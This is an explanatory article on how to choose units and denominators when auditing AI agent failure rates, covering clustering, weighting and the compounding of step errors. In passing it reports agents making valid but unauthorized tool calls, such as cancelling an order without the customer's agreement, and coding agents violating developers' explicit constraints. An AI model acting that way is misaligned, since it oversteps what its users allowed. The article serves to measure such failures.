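# Choosing the sampling unit for AI agent failure audits: steps, sessions, users or organizations

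## What an agent failure rate counts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending an email. After each action, it reads the result and decides what to do next. To find out how often an agent goes wrong in real use, an auditor takes records from its logs, judges which ones show a failure, and reports a failure rate.

An agent failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of steps, sessions, users or organizations, and the auditor has to choose which. Each choice is legitimate, but the resulting rates can differ by a factor of more than a hundred for the same month of work.

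### The log as nested records

An agent's log is a flat list of events that can be grouped by the identifiers each event carries. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents how to export activity records from the company's desktop agent Cowork, lists an organization ID, a user account ID and a session ID for every event. Another ID links everything the agent did in response to a single prompt. When a tool finishes running, the log records an event with a true-or-false field for success. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open logging convention still in development, similarly uses one record, or "span", for each operation, such as running a tool, and a conversation ID to link the records.

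Grouping events by these identifiers produces five nested levels. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually a single tool call or model call. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. A *session* is one continuous piece of work made of one or more turns, though where it begins and ends is sometimes a judgment call. The full record of a session is its *trajectory*. Sessions belong to users, and users belong to organizations.

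In this invented trajectory, a shop employee asks an agent to cancel an order, then asks it to email the customer. The cancellation task comes from hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practical guide to testing agents.

| Organization | User | Session | Turn | Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| org-07 | user-112 | s-9001 | 1 | 1 | find_order | success |
| org-07 | user-112 | s-9001 | 1 | 2 | cancel_order | failure (timed out) |
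| org-07 | user-112 | s-9001 | 1 | 3 | cancel_order | success |
| org-07 | user-112 | s-9001 | 2 | 4 | send_email | success |

An audit covered one session, from one user at one organization. The session had two turns and four steps. One step failed, but the order was still cancelled. The failure rate is 25% if it counts failed steps, 50% if it counts turns with a failed step, and 100% if it counts sessions, users or organizations with one.

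A larger example, also invented, covers a month of logs from an agent with 100 customer organizations. On average, each organization has 20 users, each user has 20 sessions, and each session has 20 steps. A session, user or organization counts as having a failure if at least one of its steps failed.

| Unit | Total in the month | With a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
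| Sessions | 40,000 | 2,400 | 6% |
| Users | 2,000 | 700 | 35% |
| Organizations | 100 | 80 | 80% |

All four rows describe the same events. The 4,000 failed steps occurred in 2,400 sessions, which belong to 700 users at 80 organizations. From steps up to organizations, the number of affected units falls, but the total number of units falls much faster, so the failure rate rises. Failures are also concentrated among certain users. Only 35% of users had a failure, but if every user had exactly 20 sessions and the 2,400 sessions with failures were distributed at random, about 71% would have had one.

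In real logs, the failure rate also rises as the unit gets larger, though usually less steeply than in these round numbers. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, analyzed 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a live business-analysis agent. Failures affected 3.6% of turns, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users. The average user had fewer than four sessions in the period, so failures had much less opportunity to accumulate than they would over 20 sessions.

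Session length varies just as much between products. SharpInsight's ordinary turns averaged 3.3 steps. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes workshops in which curators of biological data used the coding agent Claude Code. It counts 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions, or about 38 per session, and its log analysis found failures in 75 of those sessions (49%). Comparing that rate with SharpInsight's 5.6% gives almost no evidence about which agent is better, because the two studies defined failure differently and their sessions differed greatly in length.

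### Drawing, judging and dividing

An audit involves three separate choices of unit, which are easy to confuse. The *sampling unit* is what the auditor draws at random. The *judged unit* is what the auditor gives a verdict on. The *denominator unit* is what follows "per" in the reported rate.

Survey statisticians have long distinguished the unit they sample from the unit they measure, which they call the observation unit. *Bayesian SAE using Complex Survey Data* (Wakefield, 2018) gives the standard case of a researcher who wants to study individuals but has no list of them, and so samples households and measures the people inside. Choosing both units still doesn't determine the denominator. If the researcher asked each household member about smoking, the researcher could report the share of people who smoke or the share of households with a smoker.

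Agent audits mix units in the same way. For the part of their study that needed careful reading, Ren and Ahn sampled 107 sessions, deliberately overrepresenting hard ones and using weights to correct for that afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered yes-or-no questions about the 267 turns in those sessions. From this one sample, they reported some results per turn, such as a quality score for each answer, and others per session. They classified the sessions by rule, finding that 14 had gone smoothly, 34 had a user who struggled, 13 had ended blocked, and 46 showed too little to tell.

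Sometimes the available data limit the choice of sampling unit. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers sampled and judged individual tool calls from the company's public API because they could not reliably link requests into sessions. Deployments that make many calls therefore have more weight in the results.

The unit to judge should be chosen separately because verdicts at different levels can disagree. Someone judging the cancelled order as a whole would pass it because the employee asked for a cancellation and got one, while someone judging steps would record a failure. Steps can also pass when the whole task fails. Every call in a session might return "success" although the customer never agreed to the cancellation, and hamel.dev warns about this sort of valid but unauthorized call. The error field in OpenTelemetry's convention would not catch it,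 since that field is for operations that ended in an error. The guide advises judging whole tasks first, and moving to single steps once it is clear which workflows fail most.

The three units need not match, but some combinations need extra work. Suppose the auditor of the invented month draws 2,000 sessions at random and wants a rate per user. About 120 of those sessions will contain a failure, so the auditor can identify at most about 120 of the 700 affected users. The others will appear unaffected because the auditor saw, on average, only one of each user's 20 sessions. Dividing the affected users found in the sample by all the users in it would give a figure far below the true 35%, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

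### Sampling from a log

An auditor who can judge everything doesn't need sampling theory. A simple rule can check every event in a log for error messages, and Ren and Ahn counted delivery failures by rule across all 8,537 turns. Judging whether an answer was good takes a person or a capable model much longer, so most audits that need such judgments use a sample.

The *population* is everything the auditor wants to know about, for instance all 40,000 sessions in the invented month. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws the sample, here a list of session IDs. The two often differ. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, a very large collection for the field. The sessions come from chat histories that developers left in public code repositories and from developers who opted in to sharing their logs. They describe developers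 who share their logs but may not describe developers at a bank, and a larger sample from the same sources would not help to show whether they do.

A sampling frame can also omit sessions that belong in it without anyone noticing. Anthropic notes that in Cowork, sessions already open when an administrator sets up the export do not pick up the new settings. If an organization restricts outgoing network traffic and has not allowed the log collector's address, the records are silently lost.

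A sampling frame can also include too much. Of the first 120 sessions that Ren and Ahn sampled, 13 came from a single internal account. They moved the cleaning ahead of the sampling, which left 107 sessions from real users. In the full log, test traffic and clicks on suggested prompts made up 16.1% of raw turns. Long reports launched from suggested prompts came from a cache and failed to complete only 0.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for real requests, so including them would have understated the agent's failure rate.

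Once the auditor has a frame, the simplest design is a *simple random sample*. To draw 1,000 of the 40,000 sessions, the auditor numbers them all and has a computer pick 1,000 of the numbers at random. Each session has a 1-in-40 chance of selection, and every possible set of 1,000 is equally likely.

A *cluster* is a set of records that belong together, such as all the sessions of one user. In a *cluster sample*, the auditor draws whole clusters at random and judges every record in them. Drawing 50 users with about 20 sessions each again gives roughly 1,000 sessions. Statistics Canada's *Probability sampling* gives the example of a survey of which sports students play. The surveyors pick 100 schools and ask every student in the right grade. This takes less travel than contacting students all over the country, and it works when there is a list of schools but no list of students.

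An auditor of software has no travel costs but has other reasons to sample clusters. A rate per user is much easier to calculate when the sample includes all of each selected user's activity. An auditor who needs to read prompts may also get access one organization at a time, because Cowork's export contains only metadata unless an organization's administrator turns on prompt text.

Cluster sampling has two drawbacks. The first is that members of a cluster are often alike. Students at the same school, for example, tend to play the sports their school has facilities for, so the hundredth student from one school adds less information than a student from a new school. Statistics Canada therefore recommends many small clusters over a few large ones. The second is that the auditor has less control over the sample size, because nobody knows how many sessions 50 users have until those users are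 drawn.

Any sample gives a slightly different answer from the next one. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically move from sample to sample. For a simple random sample of n records in which a share p failed, the usual estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 60 of 1,000 sampled sessions had a failure, p is 6% and the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 4.5% to 7.5%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples. According to ONS, Britain's national statistics office, if someone drew 20 random samples and computed an interval from each, about 19 of the intervals would contain the true value on average.

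The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. HSE's *Sampling errors and confidence intervals*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that it leaves out bias and measurement error. These can matter even when there is no sampling error, as with SharpInsight's 3.6%, which comes from a full count for the period. When Ren and Ahn checked their failure rules against a model's closer reading of the sampled sessions, the rules had caught only a third of the problems, and Ren and Ahn concede that the rates may be too low.

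### The auditor's two problems

The auditor has to decide which rate fits the question. Only 0.5% of steps failed, but 80% of customer organizations ran into trouble, and someone who heard one figure would hardly guess the other. Ren and Ahn found that each level of their log showed something the others could not. Steps showed where the process broke, turns showed whether an answer arrived, sessions showed what the user went through, and a user's later sessions showed whether the result held up or the user came back to do the job again.

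The auditor also has to know how far to trust the estimate. The formula above suits 1,000 sessions drawn individually from the whole month. It would usually give too narrow an interval for 1,000 sessions from 50 users. How much too narrow depends on the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two sessions of the same user are, and auditors express the amount as a design effect.

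## Matching the denominator to the question

The right denominator depends on what someone will do with the rate. An engineer repairing a component needs a rate per step. A rate per session suits a manager judging service quality, and a rate per user or organization suits someone counting the people or customers affected by failures. All four rates also depend on how people use the agent, so any of them can change from month to month even if the agent stays the same.

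### Steps, for finding what to repair

A step rate is most useful for one component at a time. In the invented month, 0.5% of 800,000 steps failed, or 4,000 steps. If one tool had 1,000 failures in 10,000 calls, it would fail 10% of the time and account for a quarter of all failures, but the overall rate would not show this.

Ren and Ahn's SharpInsight study, published in November 2026, has good examples of what a breakdown by step can reveal. The agent has three modes: normal chat, short "simple" answers, and long reports written in the background. In normal mode, 15.7% of turns without a logged "thinking" step failed, compared with 0.0% of turns with one. Ren and Ahn caution that the missing step is associated with failure but may not cause it. Of the long reports that stopped abnormally, 85% did so within the first 20% of the job, so an engineer would look first at how reports start up.

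A step rate doesn't measure whether a failure left anyone worse off. It counts the agent's failed first try at cancelling the order, even though the second try worked. Many problems also never appear as failed operations. Of the 107 SharpInsight sessions that were read closely, 55 had a problem, and the checks on whether the agent had run correctly flagged only 6 of them. Another 27 were found only through what users did, such as sending the same request again.

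The step failure rate can mislead because it changes with how people use the agent. Suppose users of the invented agent start giving it long, easy jobs, which add another 800,000 steps with a failure rate of 0.1%. Failed steps rise from 4,000 to 4,800, but the rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. The rate also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. If a new version does the same jobs in half as many steps, with the same number of failures, its step failure rate doubles. An auditor can reasonably follow one tool's failure rate from month to month, but should be reluctant to compare two agents by their step failure rates.

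### Sessions, for judging the service

A session is closer to what the user wanted done, so the session failure rate is a better measure of how well the service works. But that rate depends heavily on session length. In SharpInsight's log, 3.4% of single-turn sessions had a failure, compared with 16.7% of sessions with five or more turns.

In Ren and Ahn's data, 63.4% of sessions were single-turn and 5.6% of all sessions had a failure. Their figures imply a failure rate of roughly 9.4% among longer sessions. If the single-turn share fell to half and sessions of each length kept failing at the same rate, the overall session rate would still rise from 5.6% to 6.4%, and a dashboard would show a deterioration.

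Failures also create sessions, because users come back to retry. When a SharpInsight session ended in failure, the user's next session repeated the same request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a session that ended well. The median gap before the next session was 9 minutes after a failure and 18.2 hours after a success. If 10 of 100 jobs fail and each then succeeds in a new session, the log has 10 failures in 110 sessions, or 9.1%, although 10% of jobs failed the first time. Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. Before correcting for repeated requests, Ren and Ahn found that users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%).

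The share of sessions with a failure also counts a session with five failures the same as a session with one. Hospitals face this problem when they measure harm caused by medical care, and many report more than one rate. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, ask for three:

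- adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, which they recommend for tracking harm over time
- adverse events per 100 admissions, which hospital leaders find easier to understand
- the percentage of admissions with at least one adverse event, which is convenient for lay leaders but less sensitive to improvement, because a patient with several events counts once

In the invented month, 40,000 sessions had 4,000 failed steps, or 10 failures per 100 sessions, and 6% of sessions had at least one failure. If a repair left each of the 2,400 affected sessions with a single failure, the rate would fall from 10 to 6 failures per 100 sessions, but the share of sessions with a failure would stay at 6%.

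The three hospital rates can even put the same hospitals in a different order. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement* covers 3,354 discharges from three hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 57.5 | 86.9 | 103.2 |
| Adverse events per 100 admissions | 51.8 | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Patients with at least one | 34.2% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

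Hospital C has the highest rate per patient-day and the lowest rate per admission. Dividing the rate per admission by the rate per patient-day gives the average stay, which is about 9.0 days in Hospital A, 7.2 in B and 4.6 in C. (According to the study's text, stays were longer at C than at B, which does not fit its published rates.) Patients at Hospital C were harmed at a faster rate but stayed for less time. Someone investigating daily care would start with Hospital C, while a patient about to be admitted has more reason to worry about Hospital B.

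### Coding agents per turn and per session

The same thing happens when researchers compare agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* compares agents built into code editors (IDEs) with agents that developers run from the command line. Of its 20,574 sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, and 5,785 from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line logs.

The study counts *misalignment episodes*, meaning breakdowns revealed when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and proposed episodes. A second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes, and an estimated 93% were genuine.

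The editor agents look much worse per turn, with 0.132 episodes against 0.051 for the command line, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user messages compared with three in an editor. The longest 5% of command-line sessions have about 59 or more messages, compared with 25 or more in an editor.

The study does not give a rate per session, but its tables contain enough to derive one. There were 12,231 editor sessions and 8,343 command-line sessions. Violations of a developer's explicit constraints made up 32.26% of editor episodes, 49.49% of command-line episodes and 38.33% of all episodes. These percentages are consistent only if about 64.8% of the episodes came from editors. That gives roughly 10,440 editor episodes and 5,680 command-line episodes, or about 0.85 per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session. On these derived figures, the ratio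 falls from 2.6 to about 1.25.

The study does not specify how it calculated the published per-turn figure. It could be a pooled rate, which divides all episodes by all turns, or the average of each session's own rate. If it is pooled, the derived numbers imply a mean of about 6.5 user messages per editor session and 13.3 per command-line session. Both are plausible, since a few very long sessions would pull the means well above the medians. But the researchers tested session-level differences with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares one value per session, so they may have calculated a rate for each session and averaged those. They have released their session-level data, which should show which method they used.

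Neither denominator makes the comparison fair. According to the study, the two groups also differed in which agents developers used and what they asked for. By the study's definition of failure, an episode is also visible only when the developer replies. A session with one user message therefore has almost no chance of recording a failure, and at least half of the 517 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had only one user message.

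A change in the mix of products can also produce a trend. In the study, the overall rate per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, over a period when command-line sessions became more common. If a log went from all editor turns to an even split between editor and command-line turns, its rate would fall from 0.132 to about 0.09 even if neither product improved. The authors acknowledge that their trends over time are confounded with this shift.

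### Users and organizations, within a time window

The share of users with at least one failure is the right figure for deciding how many people to notify, compensate or interview. It has no meaning without a time window, because anyone who keeps using an imperfect agent will eventually see it fail. If a user has five sessions a week, each with an independent 6% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 27% in a week, 71% in four weeks and 98% in twelve.

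An auditor can't calculate the monthly share of users who meet a failure from the weekly share alone. Suppose the same people use the agent every week, and 15% of them meet a failure in each of four weeks. The share for the four weeks could be anywhere from 15%, if the same people are affected every week, to 60%, if nobody is affected twice. Only a log that identifies users across the weeks can narrow that range.

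Ren and Ahn define their user level as a user's conversations and later outcomes "within horizon T", but say only that their log comes from a selected period. Their finding that 10.3% of users met a failure is therefore hard to compare with a monthly figure from another product. The percentage also doesn't show how often each user met a failure. About 117 of the 1,136 users did, and together they had about 246 failed sessions, roughly two each.

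OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does state a time window for its figures on user distress. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress in a chatbot's users rather than an agent's failures, but they show how much a rate can depend on its denominator. Planning support services requires the user figure, which is 700 people per million weekly users for psychosis or mania, while estimating how many messages a safety filter must catch requires the message figure.

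The two figures in OpenAI's third pair are less comparable. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure uses a broader definition, so the gap between the two reflects the difference in definition as well as the change of denominator.

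New users can lower the user rate. Suppose 1,000 new people each try the invented agent once, with the usual 6% failure rate. About 60 of them have a failed session, which brings the total to 760 affected users out of 3,000. The user rate falls from 35% to 25%, while the session rate stays at 6%. Heavier use by existing users would raise the user rate again.

The rate per organization suits questions about customers, such as how many accounts need a call or an explanation from the vendor. "At least one failure" is usually too low a threshold for this. An average organization in the invented month has 400 sessions and, at a 6% failure rate, should expect 24 with a failure. If sessions failed independently, the session rate would have to fall about 35-fold before that organization had an even chance of a month without a failure. The rate per organization therefore barely changes when large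 customers have fewer failures, and it counts an organization with one failure the same as an organization with a hundred.

The auditor could instead report the share of organizations whose session failure rate exceeded some level, perhaps one written into their contracts. This distinguishes customers with a high failure rate from those that had many failures only because they ran many sessions. But it is unreliable for small customers. With a limit of 10%, a customer with ten sessions and a true failure rate of 6% has a 12% chance of exceeding the limit by luck.

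Organization rates also need a time window and a rule for organizations that were active for only part of it. A customer that joined on the 25th has had little time to have a failure. If 50 organizations start trials during the invented month and have five sessions each, about 13 of them will have a failure, and the month's rate will fall from 80% to 62%. The auditor can restrict the rate to organizations that were active throughout the window, or report the newcomers separately.

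### Three versions of the user failure rate

People use the phrase "user failure rate" for at least three quantities. Suppose there are *U* users, and user *i* has *nᵢ* sessions, of which *fᵢ* failed. The *pooled session rate* adds up everyone's failed sessions and divides by everyone's sessions:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The *mean of users' own rates* works out a rate for each user first, then averages across users:

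$$\text{mean user rate} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_i \frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

The *share of users affected* counts the users with at least one failed session. The bracket equals 1 for such a user and 0 for anyone else:

$$\text{share affected} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i \geq 1]$$

The pooled rate is the chance that a session picked at random from the log failed, which is what a support team needs to predict its workload. The mean user rate is the chance of failure if the auditor picks a user at random and then picks one of that user's sessions at random, so it describes how reliable the agent is for an average user. The share affected is the chance that a user picked at random had at least one failed session during the window.

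In this invented example, four light users have 5 sessions each and one heavy user has 80:

| Case | Failures among the four light users | Failures for the heavy user | Pooled rate | Mean user rate | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user fails less often | 2, 1, 1 and 0 | 4 | 8% | 17% | 80% |
| Everyone fails equally often | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Heavy user fails more often | 1, 0, 0 and 0 | 20 | 21% | 9% | 40% |

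The pooled rate and the mean user rate agree only in the middle row. In the top row the mean is about twice the pooled rate, and in the bottom row it is less than half. An auditor who switched rates between two reports could announce a large change in reliability that never happened. The top row is also better than the bottom row on the pooled rate but worse on the other two.

The difference comes from the weights. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, write an average over individuals as an average over clusters in which each cluster counts in proportion to its size. Applied here, the pooled rate counts the heavy user as four users and each light user as a quarter of one. A little algebra gives the size of the gap. If *rᵢ* is user *i*'s own failure rate and *n̄* is the mean number of sessions per user, then

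$$\text{pooled rate} - \text{mean user rate} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i, r_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

where the covariance is positive if heavy users fail more often and negative if they fail less often. In the top row it is −1.8, and dividing by 20 sessions per user gives −0.09, the nine points between 17% and 8%.

The share of users affected can never be lower than the mean user rate, because an affected user counts as 1 in the share and as at most 1 in the mean. Ren and Ahn did not publish a mean user rate for SharpInsight, but it can be no higher than 10.3%, the share of users affected. The pooled session rate was 5.6%. The 10.3% and 5.6% figures are not enough to tell whether SharpInsight's heavy users did better or worse than its light ones.

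### When heavy users differ from light ones

Statisticians call this situation *informative cluster size*. Here the cluster is a user, and its size is the user's number of sessions. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give a definition from Hoffman and others. Leaving out any other variables, cluster size is *not* informative if

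$$E(Y_H \mid N) = E(Y_H)$$

where *N* is the number of sessions a user had, and *Y_H* is 1 if a randomly chosen session of that user failed and 0 if it did not. In words, knowing how much someone used the agent would not help to predict whether one of their sessions failed.

The standard examples come from biology and medicine. Seaman and colleagues describe an experiment that exposes pregnant animals to a toxin. The most susceptible mothers may have smaller litters and a higher proportion of pups with birth defects, so pups from small litters are more likely to have defects. In dental studies, patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition.

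Agent logs can show the same pattern. A user who meets failures early may give up, leaving a short history with a high failure rate, and Ren and Ahn warn that users who fail silently leave first. Practice may also make heavy users better at phrasing requests. But heavy users could instead have higher failure rates, because they may bring harder jobs and because repeating failed requests adds to a user's session count. An auditor therefore has no good reason to assume a direction and should calculate both averages.

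Researchers who run cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole groups such as hospitals or schools to a treatment, have worked on this problem in detail. They must decide on the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe an invented trial in which the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100 people. The average effect is about 1.4 across people and 3 across clusters. For a hospital program meant to reduce deaths, they favor the average across patients, because it measures the effect on the population. For a program meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average across doctors may also be of interest.

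This can matter in real trials too. Kahan, Blette and colleagues reanalyzed a published trial and estimated odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome under the two treatments. The odds ratio was 1.38 (p = 0.17) for one estimand and 1.83 (p = 0.03) for another, so only the second was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The choice between a pooled rate and a mean user rate matters more often for an audit that reports a failure rate than for a trial that reports a difference. The two averages differ whenever the failure rate varies with usage, but they show different improvements only when the size of the improvement varies with usage. If a new version of an agent lowers every user's failure rate by two points and usage stays the same, both averages fall by two points, however far apart they were to begin with.

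Mixed-effects models, a common choice for clustered data, can introduce another average. Kahan, Li and colleagues show that these models weight each cluster by the precision of its result, which depends on the cluster's size and the intraclass correlation. When cluster size is informative, the estimate can differ from both the pooled rate and the mean user rate, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, this kind of weighting would put the failure rate in the top row of the example at about 14%, compared with a pooled rate of 8% and a mean user rate of 17%.

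Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed *within-cluster resampling* in 2001 for analyses that should give every cluster equal weight. *Novel Non-Negative Variance Estimator for (Modified) Within-Cluster Resampling* (2019) describes the procedure. The analyst draws one record at random from each cluster, analyzes those records, repeats the process many times and averages the results. In the top row of the example, the chance of drawing a failed session is 40% for the first light user, 20% for the second and third, 0% for the fourth and 5% for the heavy user. The average of these chances is 17%, which equals the mean user rate.

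For a plain failure rate, the auditor can get 17% directly by averaging the users' rates. Resampling is more useful for complicated analyses, such as a regression of failures on task type. But even for these, Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) explain in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* that weighting each record by one over its cluster's size gives an equivalent answer in large samples with less computing.

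An auditor who picks one session from every user to cover the log fairly can easily mistake the share of those sessions that failed for the session failure rate. Under resampling, that share averages 17% in the top row, about twice the true rate of 8%.

Published trials seldom give readers enough information to notice such a mix-up. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of trial reports, found 11 trials that used methods that can handle informative cluster size. None clearly stated whether the estimate was an average over individuals or over clusters. Only three trials in the whole review reported the size of each cluster, which readers need to judge whether size might be informative.

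*CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) asks trial researchers to state how they weight individuals and clusters, and to describe the population of clusters as well as the population of people. An agent audit can do this in a sentence, such as "Among users with at least one session in November, the average user had a failure in 17% of sessions, counting each user equally." This is much less ambiguous than "The user failure rate was 17%," which could mean any of three quantities.

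## Why a step failure rate does not give a session failure rate

A step failure rate is usually the easiest rate to obtain, because a program can compute it from the success field of each event. But people who judge a service want the session failure rate. The short formula for converting one into the other assumes that every step has the same risk of failure and that no failure affects any other step, and neither assumption holds for real agents.

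### The compounding formula

Suppose each step fails with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and a session counts as failed if at least one of its steps fails. Each step succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Because the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case the session fails:

$$P(\text{session fails}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

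Suppose two hypothetical agents do the same jobs. Agent A fails 1% of its steps and takes 10 steps per session, while Agent B fails 0.5% of its steps and takes 40. The formula gives a session failure rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, for A and 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18.2%, for B. Someone who compared only step failure rates would pick B, even though its sessions fail almost twice as often.

In the invented month, 0.5% of steps failed and the average session had 20 steps. The formula gives a session failure rate of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, which is about 3,800 sessions. The log has only 2,400 failed sessions, or 6%.

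One relation between the two rates holds with or without independence:

$$\text{session rate} = \frac{\text{step rate} \times \text{mean steps per session}}{\text{mean failed steps per failed session}}$$

In the month's log, sessions averaged 0.1 failed steps (0.5% × 20). The 4,000 failed steps fell in 2,400 sessions, so each failed session had an average of 1.67 failed steps. Dividing 0.1 by 1.67 gives a session failure rate of 6%. If steps had failed independently in sessions of 20 steps, the average failed session would have had only 1.05 failed steps. The whole gap between 1.05 and 1.67 therefore comes from failures that bunch within sessions. Without the average number of failed steps per failed session, an auditor can only say that the 4,000 failures affected between 200 sessions (0.5%), if every step in them failed, and 4,000 sessions (10%), if each had only one.

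Varying session lengths can account for some of the bunching. If half the sessions had 5 steps and half had 35, the average would still be 20, but the formula would give a session failure rate of 9.3%. If 90% had 5 steps and 10% had 155, the rate would be 7.6%, because many of the failures would fall in a few very long sessions.

Differences in difficulty between sessions can have a larger effect. If a tenth of sessions had a step failure rate of 5% and the rest never failed, the overall step failure rate would still be 0.5%, and 6.4% of 20-step sessions would have at least one failure.

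A third possibility is that failures cause more failures. If steps failed 0.31% of the time before a session's first failure, 2,400 sessions would have at least one failure. The other 1,600 failures would have to occur in the roughly 23,000 steps that follow a first failure, so about 7% of those steps would fail.

The month's totals fit the last two explanations about equally well, but the two explanations call for different repairs. If some jobs are hard, an engineer should find out which ones. If failures cause further failures, preventing the first one would also prevent many of the later ones.

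### When errors lead to more errors

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by planting errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put varying rates of errors into a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Hard tasks can't explain the further drop, since the researchers set the error rate. Larger models showed the same effect.

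Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the compounding formula more directly. Mittal used nine models and 10,664 trajectories on synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances, where a simulator can check the answer exactly. Mittal varied the number of dependent steps and fitted three curves to the decline in success. The compounding curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed near perfect up to some number of steps and then collapsed.

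That collapse is easiest to see in the task closest to real agent work. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, and it could learn where to go next only by inspecting the current node. If the formula held, success at 16 hops would be the square of success at 8 hops:

| Model | Measured at 8 hops | Formula's figure for 16 hops | Measured at 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
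| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell, so the smaller gaps could be partly noise. One weak model even did better at 16 hops than at 4. Most of the models are about two years old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Mittal found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a trajectory and that agents rarely recovered from it. In long trajectories, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This decline could come from old errors carried forward rather than from the increasing risk of new errors that Mittal infers. The average includes steps taken after an error, and one wrong balance makes the next one wrong too.

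Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. Compounding the mean would give much lower figures, since 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Mittal may have compounded each model's reliability separately and then averaged the results. If a quarter of the combinations were almost perfectly reliable, the average would stay near 25% even for long tasks. An auditor who instead pools easy and hard sessions into one step rate before compounding can badly overstate the session failure rate.

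### When the agent repairs its errors

The formula treats any failed step as a failed session, but agents often fix their own mistakes. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of its errors, independently each time, the chance that a session contains an unrecovered error is

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If agent B recovers from half its errors and agent A recovers from none, B's session failure rate falls from 18.2% to 9.5%, the same as A's.

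Agents recover from errors often enough to make a large difference to the measured failure rate. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. Of these, 610 passed and 1,184 failed. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Counting every run with an error as a failure would therefore give a failure rate of about 90%, compared with 66% by final result.

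In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors, usually within two or three steps. The share they recovered from was 54.8% in the main set of computer tasks but only 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Within the computer tasks, it was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the share varies this much between tasks and models, an auditor can't safely borrow a value of *r* from another product.

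The effect of recovering from one error also depends on whether the agent recovers from the others. When agents recovered from all their errors, they completed 60.0% of tasks. When they recovered from only some, they completed 18.0%, no better than the 20.6% when they recovered from none. An unrecovered error therefore doesn't always make the task fail.

The recovery rate itself depends on how researchers count. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) examines 12,163 failed actions by agents controlling robots:

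| How the study counts recoveries | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| All failures, within 10 actions | 38.9% |
| All failures, by the end of the episode | 57.7% |
| By the end, with each episode weighted equally | 60.7% |
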